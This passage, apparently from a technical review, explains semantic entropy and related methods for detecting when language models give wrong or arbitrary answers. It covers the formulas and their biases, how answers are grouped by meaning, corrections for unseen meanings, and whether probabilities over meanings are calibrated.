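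They also report a 7.2% loss on paraphrases, from an AUROC of 0.998 on the original training answers to 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. This loss combines the effects of new wording and new questions. On new questions with the original wording, the same model's AUROC was about 0.94. The stock openings may therefore account for only 0.01 or 0.02 of the drop, which is within the variation between test runs.

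Larger changes in wording can reduce performance far more. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used a probe-like method to look for a single direction indicating honesty in the activations of five models from four families. The AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the researchers replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or translated the questions into another language and back. This result does not directly contradict that of Cho and colleagues, because the study reworded the questions and tested models fine-tuned on incorrect responses.

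Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered question-and-answer pairs by adding typos, using unusual word order or translating them. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in performance could not simply come from using an old probe on unfamiliar text. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still tended to fall as the text became less predictable to the model. They did not test natural paraphrases, which they considered difficult to generate reliably and still make unusual enough.

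## Grouping sampled answers by meaning

An evaluator can let the model produce different wordings of an answer instead of writing paraphrases for it to score. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness, and the evaluator groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the model has learned who wrote Frankenstein, all ten answers should name Mary Shelley, however they are phrased; otherwise, they will probably name several people.

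Kuhn and colleagues built their measure of semantic entropy on this idea in 2023. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined the calculation and tested it on newer models. Unlike a truthfulness probe, the method needs no examples labelled true or false.

### The algorithm

The evaluator first samples several answers from the model according to its own probabilities. Both papers used ten in their main experiments.

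Two answers then go in the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. Entailment in one direction is not enough. "Mary Shelley, who was English" entails "Mary Shelley", but the short answer doesn't entail the long one, so they go in separate groups.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. They put the question in front of each answer because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own, so it entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

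The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and only nine if they all mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgements by hand for each of two datasets, and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

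Finally, the evaluator adds up the probabilities within each group $C$ and computes the entropy over groups:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} P(C \mid x)\,\ln P(C \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with two sets of answers to the question about France.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| 0.4 | "Rome" | "It's Paris" |
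| 0.1 | "London" | "London" |
| **Entropy over strings** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Ordinary entropy is the same for both sets. Semantic entropy falls to 0.33 in the second, because 0.9 of the probability is on one city.

### The 2023 formula and its correction

The exact formula requires every possible answer, and the evaluator has only ten. Kuhn and colleagues approximated it by averaging the logarithms of the group probabilities. With $k$ groups in the sample, this gives

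$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

They describe this as an unbiased estimate of semantic entropy, but Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* that it is biased. Averaging logarithms works if each meaning enters the average as often as the model would produce it, but the formula counts every group once, whether it contains nine answers or one.

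The second set in the Paris table shows how large the error can be. The groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the formula gives −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or 1.20 nats, instead of the correct entropy of 0.33. The entropy of two outcomes cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" stayed in separate groups, the formula would give 1.30, so merging them lowers the score by only 0.10 instead of about 0.6.

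The scores can still be useful for ranking questions, which is all that AUROC measures, because unlikely answers and small groups raise the score. No simple replacement could have been unbiased either, since *SENECA* (2026) notes that unbiased estimators of discrete entropy do not exist in general.

Farquhar and colleagues divide each group's probability by the total for all the sampled groups and weight each logarithm by the result:

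$$\hat p_i = \frac{P(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(C_j \mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_i \hat p_i \ln \hat p_i$$

The division is also necessary because length normalisation replaces each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For the three wordings of Mary Shelley's name in the Frankenstein example, these means are 0.59, 0.79 and 0.46, which add up to 1.85, too large to be a probability.

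### Counting the samples

Some companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues estimate a group's probability as its share of the sampled answers, so a group with seven of ten answers gets 0.7. They call the entropy calculated from these estimates *discrete semantic entropy* and found that it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

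Counting the samples with each meaning has an advantage over adding up their probabilities when an answer has many wordings. Suppose the model gives Mary Shelley a probability of 0.70, spread evenly over 100 wordings at 0.007 each, and gives "Percy Shelley" 0.20 and "Lord Byron" 0.10, each with only one wording. Ten samples might contain seven different wordings of Mary Shelley, two copies of "Percy Shelley" and one "Lord Byron". Counting gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the model's probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct strings gives Mary Shelley only 0.049, or 14% after dividing by the total for all three answers.

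Weighting by raw probability can therefore reintroduce surface-form competition, because the sum leaves out wordings that the model did not happen to produce. Length normalisation probably hides much of this problem by making the weights of long and short answers more alike, which brings the result closer to a count.

The results in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) fit this explanation. The paper tests three chat models on four datasets, with 800 test questions for each of the twelve combinations. The table gives the average AUROC over these combinations.

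| Estimate of semantic entropy | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Raw probabilities | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Length-normalised probabilities | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.749 | 0.781 |

With five samples, counting and length-normalised weighting perform almost identically, and raw weighting does slightly worse. With two samples, raw weighting does better than counting, which can give only two scores: 0 if the answers agree and 0.69 if they differ.

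The Bayesian estimate proposed by Ciosek and colleagues also combines the counts with the string probabilities, but it starts from a range of possible distributions over meanings and rules out any that give a meaning less probability than the total for its sampled wordings. A single answer with a string probability of 0.95 is then enough to show that the entropy is low. The method can also draw extra samples for questions where the estimate is still imprecise. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC.

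A small sample also tends to miss rare meanings, which makes the entropy estimate too low. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the expected shortfall from counting as roughly $(r-1)/2n$ nats for $r$ categories when the number of samples $n$ is large. For the three authors in the Frankenstein example and ten samples, that is about 0.1 out of 0.80. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found such a shortfall in practice by comparing estimates from small samples with estimates from 100 answers. Using the string probabilities did not remove it.

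### What the two papers found

Kuhn and colleagues tested Meta's OPT base models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. They counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. This rule matched human judgement on 96% of a sample from TriviaQA and 89% of one from CoQA.

For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than both ordinary entropy and a measure of word overlap among the samples. It also did better than *P(True)*, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Its lead grew with model size.

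The number of groups alone also helped predict whether the model's answer was right. On TriviaQA, the ten samples formed 3.89 groups on average when the answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Using the number of groups as the uncertainty score gave an AUROC of 0.79, not far below that of semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the averages were 1.77 and 1.27, it gave only 0.66.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences, without seeing the supporting passages supplied with some questions. GPT-3.5 judged entailment, and GPT-4 judged whether a separate answer, sampled with little randomness, matched the reference. The table gives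 the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Farquhar and colleagues also measured *rejection accuracy*, the accuracy on the questions that remain after a system declines the most uncertain ones. If a model would get 60 of 100 questions right but declines 20, including 15 it would have gotten wrong, its accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. They averaged this accuracy over all possible cut-offs, and semantic entropy again did best.

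Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 little-known people, which they split into 150 claims, 45 of them false. They had a model write six questions that each claim might answer, sampled three new answers per question, and averaged the counting version of semantic entropy over the questions. They used questions because, if they had simply generated each sentence again, the new sentence might have described a person's family instead of their job. Their method had a higher AUROC than P(True) or directly asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) had slightly better accuracy on the remaining claims only once the most uncertain 20% were rejected.

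### How much of the gain comes from paraphrase

Semantic entropy could beat P(True) or a classifier for many reasons, so comparing it with ordinary entropy, also computed from ten sampled answers per question, gives more direct evidence about paraphrase. In the table, ordinary entropy is length-normalised. The OPT results are for the 30-billion-parameter model, and those from Aichberger and colleagues use a corrected formula for semantic entropy.

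| Study | Test | Ordinary entropy | Semantic entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | CoQA | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.014 |
| Kuhn and colleagues | TriviaQA, short answers | 0.802 | 0.828 | 0.026 |
| Aichberger and colleagues | CoQA | 0.732 | 0.767 | 0.035 |
| Aichberger and colleagues | TriviaQA, short answers | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.032 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Five datasets, sentences | 0.691 | 0.790 | 0.099 |
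| Aichberger and colleagues | TruthfulQA, sentences | 0.482 | 0.864 | 0.382 |

The gains are larger for full sentences, which have more possible wordings, as we would expect if the gains come from grouping paraphrases. But the studies also differ in their models, questions, grading and formulas. Within the 2023 study, the gain was smaller on CoQA than on TriviaQA, although CoQA has longer and more varied answers. This may be because CoQA was easier. The model could read the passage each question was about and answered 82% of the questions correctly, so the samples rarely disagreed in meaning.

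The flawed 2023 formula allows a better comparison because it reduces to the usual estimate of ordinary entropy, the average of $-\ln P(y \mid x)$ over the sampled answers, when every answer forms its own group. Any difference between the two scores should then come mainly from the grouping.

Aichberger and colleagues report both scores for four sizes of OPT. Grouping raised AUROC by 0 to 2 points on CoQA and 1 to 2 points on TriviaQA compared with length-normalised entropy. Compared with entropy without length normalisation, it added 2 to 5 points on CoQA but made almost no difference on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, grouping under the 2023 formula lowered AUROC at three of the four sizes. Correcting the formula raised AUROC from 0.438 to 0.864 for the largest model.

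The large gain on TruthfulQA required grouping but did not come from grouping alone. A corrected formula based on counts is useless without groups, because if a model gives ten differently worded sentences and each is its own group, the entropy is ln 10 for every question.

The grading on TruthfulQA is another reason for caution. Aichberger and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its word overlap with a true reference answer was much higher than with a false one. Since true and false reference answers often share most of their words, this rule could reject many correct answers.

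Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, also varies their wording, but this helps semantic entropy only if the answers still have clear meanings to group. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on both datasets. At high temperatures on CoQA, ordinary entropy did better than semantic entropy, even though the answers varied more. At 1.5, many answers were nonsense, and the equivalence test was right only 61% of the time.

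The evidence supports a modest benefit from grouping short answers, perhaps one to three points of AUROC. The benefit is probably larger for full sentences, but these experiments do not separate it well from the effects of other changes in the calculation.

### Errors that repeat

If a model names Percy Shelley in all ten samples, the samples form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if the model names Mary Shelley all ten times. Drawing more samples or improving the grouping cannot fix this, because the model's answers do agree.

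Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. This also excludes the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA when a model repeats them consistently.

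They argue that confabulations nevertheless make up a large part of all errors, because semantic entropy beat the classifier trained on activations even though the classifier could in principle detect any kind of error. This is fairly weak evidence, since the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have been a poor detector.

High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate an error either, because some questions have many correct answers. McCabe and colleagues built a small dataset of such questions, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. They say these methods measure how diverse the meanings are rather than factual error.

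Semantic entropy also gives one value for each question, not one for each answer. In the Frankenstein example, it is 0.80 nats whether the user sees "Mary Shelley" or "Percy Shelley". The meaning probabilities differ between the two answers, at 0.70 for Mary Shelley and 0.20 for Percy Shelley.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have outperformed semantic entropy in several tests. McCabe and colleagues compared about ten uncertainty scores on four datasets and five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Three scores shared the top rank and beat every version of semantic entropy. One was *kernel language entropy*, which uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into separate groups. The other two estimate how many different meanings the model could produce.

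One of these two borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many meanings appear only once in the sample, the sample probably missed others. When $n$ answers contain $k$ meanings, and $f$ of those meanings appear only once, the basic estimate of the total number of meanings is $kn/(n-f)$. For example, ten answers with three meanings, one of which appears once, give 30/9, or about 3.3. The success of these scores is consistent with the earlier finding that a simple count of groups works well on TriviaQA.

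*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that take images as well as text, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC by answer length, along with the number of times the model must run for each question.

| Method | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy at any token | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
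| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy had a clear advantage over token entropy only on long answers. On short ones, the model often gave exactly the same answer again. Ten answers to a multiple-choice science question formed only 1.4 groups on average, and many questions therefore had a semantic entropy of zero. Semantic entropy also showed no gain on sentences, which is harder to reconcile with the paraphrase explanation because those samples formed more than five groups on average. But token entropy was calculated from a single extra answer rather than the same ten samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping.

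P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.71 across all the tests, about the same as in the 2024 study, but here semantic entropy did no better. Its average rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from models with at least 26 billion parameters, P(True) reached 0.76, against 0.72 for kernel language entropy, with less than a fifth of the computation. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested it might become more competitive.

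Seifi and colleagues got their best results by combining methods that need little computation. They used token entropy for short answers and P(True) for longer ones, and treated an answer as uncertain if the model replied "UNKNOWN" when given that option. The combination had an average AUROC of 0.79 across all tests, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy and 0.71 for semantic entropy, and needed only three runs of the model per question.

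## When answers are grouped wrongly

Semantic entropy depends on a test that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. When Kuhn and colleagues checked this test by hand, it was right more than 90% of the time, but the answers were fairly short. A wrong judgement can split one meaning into two groups or put two meanings in one group. The table shows what each error does in the Frankenstein example.

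| Grouping | Group probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "It was written by Mary Shelley" in a group of its own | 0.45, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.26 |
| Mary and Percy Shelley in one group | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Full sentence alone, other Mary wordings with Percy | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.86 |

Splitting paraphrases of the right answer into separate groups restores the original problem. The largest group has a probability of only 0.45, so a system that abstains below 0.5 gives no answer, although the model puts 0.70 on the right author. Merging different answers into one group creates false confidence. If the system replies "Percy Shelley", that answer's group has a probability of 0.90, although the model gives Percy only 0.20.

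In the last row, the two errors almost cancel, so the entropy is close to the correct 0.80 even though the groups are badly wrong. A plausible entropy therefore does not prove that the grouping worked. AUROC is even less direct evidence, because it depends only on how the scores rank right and wrong answers.

### Answers that differ only in detail

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the equivalence test is the main weakness of these methods. In one of their examples, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A short answer is "Charles Darwin", and a longer one adds that he published the book in 1859. Two-way entailment puts these answers in separate groups because the short one doesn't entail the date.

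The entailment judgement is correct here, but answering the question required only the author's name. Hoche and colleagues want to test for *factual equivalence*, which holds when two answers give the same fact in reply to the question, whatever else they add.

They used answers to Natural Questions to measure how far the usual tests are from this. Some of these tests compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes for each text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The table gives the average score for each kind of pair, with scores from their own trained encoder in the last column. Each kind had 1,000 pairs except the last, which had 491.

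| Pair | Same answer? | Usual test | Usual score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | Entailment | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General-purpose embeddings | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | No | The answering model's activations | 0.87 | 0.35 |

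Entailment probability and embedding similarity are on different scales, so 0.29 and 0.80 are not strictly comparable. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same encoder before and after training. Before training, it gave contradictory sentences an average similarity of 0.91 and matching pairs of a sentence and a bare answer only 0.36, although the matching pairs should have scored higher. After training, the averages were 0.45 for contradictory sentences and 0.57 for matching pairs.

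### Training a test of factual equivalence

To train the encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama-3.1-8B. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example combined two right answers, $a$ and $c$, with a wrong answer $w$ to the same question. With $s$ for similarity, the training minimised

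$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,w) - s(a,c) + 0.2\big)$$

The loss is zero when the similarity between the two right answers exceeds the similarity between $a$ and the wrong answer by at least 0.2. The encoder receives the question with each answer.

They then put the encoder into existing uncertainty methods and changed nothing else. The table gives the average AUROC over 18 model and dataset combinations, half of them with questions about images.

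| Method | Usual comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, counting | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy, string probabilities | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of embedding similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

AUROC improved in 120 of 126 comparisons across all the methods tested. The new test also takes about 0.03 seconds per question instead of more than a second, because the encoder processes each answer once rather than each pair of answers.

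The gains vary widely. Semantic entropy rose from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA but only from 0.637 to 0.666 on ADVQA, a set of deliberately difficult image questions. The starting figures are also unusually low. On WebQuestions, semantic entropy began at 0.488, slightly worse than chance, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.79 on their datasets. Hoche and colleagues did not limit the length or form of the answers, so the models could add different details. Two-way entailment fails most often on such answers, and the benefit would probably be smaller for brief ones.

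A further experiment supports the idea that the encoder learned to separate facts. The AUROC of the last method in the table fell from 0.759 to 0.705 when the wrong answers used in training came from other questions, and so differed in topic as well as in fact. It fell to 0.650 when training included no wrong answers, which is below the 0.679 of the untrained encoder. Leaving out the question reduced it only to 0.742.

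The paired tests are the best direct evidence that answers can be compared more accurately, but they don't show that the complete groups are right. The test pairs came from the same dataset and generating model as the training examples, though from different questions. Training also treats all right answers to a question as equivalent, which is false for a request such as "Name a city in Europe".

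Training also never compares two wrong answers, and none of the four tests measures whether the encoder can separate wrong answers such as "Percy Shelley" and "Lord Byron". Hoche and colleagues do show that two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France get a similarity of 0.98, but an encoder that grouped all wrong answers together would also give that pair a high score.

A change that raises AUROC may even make the grouping worse. Hoche and colleagues treat a similarity above 0.5 as a match when forming groups. Raising this threshold to 0.7 increased the AUROC of the counting method from 0.724 to 0.751. But matching pairs of a sentence and a bare answer had an average similarity of 0.57, so the higher threshold would probably split many of these pairs.

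### When groups depend on the order of the answers

Equivalence in meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Pairwise judgements of equivalence can break this rule. A test might match the bare answer "Shelley" with both "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley", but correctly treat the two full names as different.

Suppose ten samples contain "Mary Shelley" four times, "Shelley" three times and "Percy Shelley" three times. The standard algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, so the first answer drawn determines the grouping.

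| First answer | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary Shelley" | 7 and 3 | 0.61 |
| "Percy Shelley" | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| "Shelley" | 10 | 0 |

The same ten answers therefore have a 30% chance of producing an entropy of zero, depending only on their order.

*HEDGE* (2025), which deals with questions about images, merges every chain of matching answers into one group, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. But a single answer of "Shelley" then always puts Mary and Percy in the same group. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups, which suits ambiguous answers better.

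*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats each judgement as a noisy measurement and forms the groups from all the judgements at once. It proves an upper limit on the error in the entropy, which depends on the fraction of answers in the wrong group, but the proof assumes that the number of meanings is known.

### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

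*Kernel language entropy* replaces the yes-or-no grouping decision with a weight for each pair of answers. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that ordinary grouping treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house". In their method, an entailment model judges each pair in both directions, and each judgement adds 1 to the weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral or 0 for contradiction. Two paraphrases get a weight of 2, while a short answer and a more detailed version usually get 1.5.

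These weights form a matrix $W$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the calculation is

$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL}, \qquad \text{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, rescaled to sum to one. When the answers are closely connected, one eigenvalue dominates and the entropy is low. The setting $t$ controls how strongly a given weight links two answers.

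The next table applies this to ten invented samples, using $t = 0.3$ and assuming that the entailment model judges every pair correctly. Semantic entropy is calculated from the number of samples in each group.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases of "Mary Shelley" | 0 | 0.15 |
| Five "Mary Shelley", five that add "in 1818" | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Five "Mary Shelley", five "Percy Shelley" | 0.69 | 1.37 |

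Kernel language entropy, unlike semantic entropy, can distinguish the harmless extra date from a real disagreement about the author. It reduces the error caused by a failed two-way test but does not improve the test itself, so two paraphrases that the entailment model labels a contradiction still get a weight of zero.

Ten paraphrases don't score zero, so the scores are also not entropies over meanings in the usual sense. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix reproduces semantic entropy exactly, but the version they recommend uses the weights above. That version doesn't produce a probability for Mary Shelley that an operator could compare with a threshold.

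Nikitin and colleagues evaluate their method almost entirely by AUROC and similar measures of the final score, across 60 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the method's average AUROC over five datasets was 0.79, against 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True). For Falcon 40B Instruct, it was 0.79, against 0.75 for semantic entropy. They attribute the advantage to answers that are similar but not strictly equivalent, and give an example. They did not compare the method's weights with human judgements of similarity.

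Later results fit this explanation. Kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy by almost seven points on the unrestricted answers that Hoche and colleagues collected. But in a 2026 study that asked for answers "as briefly as possible", kernel language entropy did slightly worse, averaging 0.77 to semantic entropy's 0.79 over 20 combinations of model and dataset.

### Grouping by embeddings

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) still groups the answers, but by distances between embeddings instead of entailment. It embeds each answer together with its question, then tries different numbers of groups, each built around one of the sampled answers. It rejects any grouping in which a group is too spread out, and chooses among the rest by weighing how compact the groups are against how far apart they lie. Finally, it computes entropy over the groups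 in the usual way.

The new method had the best AUROC, or tied for best, in 15 of the 20 combinations, but the improvement was very small. The method averaged 0.791, compared with 0.786 for ordinary semantic entropy, while the reported uncertainty on each result was 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two grouping settings for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC, which requires questions with known answers. The results show that embeddings can replace entailment with little loss on short answers, but not that embeddings group those answers better.

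The method also tends to split answers that mean the same thing. It puts all answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise starts its search at two groups. If a model names Mary Shelley in ten answers but uses two different wordings, the method would normally create at least two groups and report some uncertainty.

McCabe and colleagues did the human check that is missing here, but on a different embedding method. GPT-4o-mini answered each question in a small dataset 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. Most questions needed answers of only a few words. The table gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with the person about whether the two answers meant the same thing.

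| Method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, fixed radius of 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, automatic density-based grouping | 0.69 | 0.60 |

In the last column, every disagreement is a false split. Even the best method wrongly separated 11% of the pairs, so splitting is a problem for short answers too. Embeddings came close to entailment with a well-chosen radius, but were much further from it with automatic grouping.

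### Meanings that the sample misses

Even with perfect grouping, entropy from a small sample tends to be too low, because rare meanings may not appear in it. In the Frankenstein example, the chance of never drawing "Lord Byron" in ten answers is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. McCabe and colleagues consider a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. They calculate that if the possible answers to a question have more than four meanings, ten samples will probably miss at least one.

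Their correction relies on the same clue as the ecologists' count of unseen species, the number of meanings that appear only once. If $f$ of the $n$ answers are the only ones with their meaning, the estimated *coverage*, the total probability of the meanings already seen, is $C = 1 - f/n$. With $\hat p_i$ for the observed share of meaning $i$, the corrected entropy is

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{C\hat p_i \,\ln (C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-C\hat p_i)^n}$$

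Multiplying by $C$ reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with the reduced probability would appear in the sample, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight.

This formula also comes from ecology. It fails if all ten answers have different meanings, because $C$ is then zero. If no meaning appears exactly once, $C$ is one and the formula leaves no probability for unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues therefore also estimate the number of meanings from the entailment scores between answers. They take the larger of the two estimates and replace $C$ with the number of observed meanings divided by that estimate.

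The correction was tested by comparing entropy computed from ten answers with entropy from 100. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over five models.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Ecological formula | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Questions with many correct answers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

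The combined estimate had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. This is direct evidence that the entropy estimate is better, but not that the groups are, because the 100-answer reference used the same equivalence test. Among eleven uncertainty scores ranked by AUROC, the corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, ahead of the uncorrected versions.

The correction can also increase the error from a false split. Suppose all ten answers name Mary Shelley, but the equivalence test puts one long sentence in its own group. The entropy should be zero. Uncorrected counting gives 0.33, and the ecological formula raises this to 0.53 because it treats the stray sentence as evidence of unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that false splits raise the entropy while missing meanings lower it. Correcting only one of these errors can therefore move the estimate further from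 the true value.

The later *SENECA* estimator reserves some probability for unseen meanings even if no meaning appears exactly once. It sets this amount so that, if that much probability were really missing, a sample of this size would be expected to miss about that much. In simulations with ten samples and known entropies, it had the lowest average error for all eight families of distributions when there were more categories than samples. A variant of the estimator ranked third by AUROC at detecting wrong answers from language models.

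A more accurate count doesn't always improve error detection. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined a count of rare meanings with a measure of how the answers are connected, again using 100 answers as the reference. With five samples, this method reduced the average error in the number of meanings from 4.18 to 2.86 and raised the mean AUROC from 0.671 to 0.694. With ten samples, it reduced the counting error from 3.65 to 3.01, but its AUROC was 0.694, lower than the 0.705 for uncorrected entropy.

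## Whether probabilities over meanings are calibrated

Studies of semantic entropy have mostly used AUROC, which does not measure calibration. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work largely neglected calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) found that the probabilities that base models assign to meanings are usually calibrated, although the models are trained only to predict the next token.

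### A language model as a classifier of meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues start from a *collapsing function*, which takes a question and a written answer and returns a class. If the classes are meanings, the total probability of the answers in each class is its meaning probability, and the language model becomes a classifier of meanings.

The *semantic confidence* is the probability of the most probable class, which is 0.70 in the Frankenstein example. A model has *semantic calibration* if the top class is correct for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 0.70, and likewise at every other confidence level.

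This definition covers only the top answer. A model could satisfy it and still put misleading probabilities on "Percy Shelley" and "Lord Byron". Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of the whole distribution too strong a property to expect.

### Why next-token training might produce calibration

Training a base model minimises its *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the real text. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.70 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 0.643 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. In the Frankenstein example, this moves Mary Shelley's total from 0.70 to 0.60. The plain string "Mary Shelley" falls from 0.35 to 0.30, so it keeps its wording share of one half. The average change in loss is

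$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.60} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.40} \approx -0.023 \text{ nats}$$

The model loses a little when its top answer is right, but gains more when that answer is wrong. How the probability is split across wordings doesn't affect the result, because the same factor applies to every wording.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove this more generally. For any collapsing function, a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its expected loss. The adjustment may depend on the semantic confidence but must treat all strings in the top class alike. They also prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such adjustments could lower its loss only a little. Under their bound, a calibration error of 0.10 means that adjustments could lower the loss by at least 0.02 nats, but with an error of 0.02 the possible reduction might be less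 than 0.001 nats. Training therefore puts much less pressure on small errors than on large ones.

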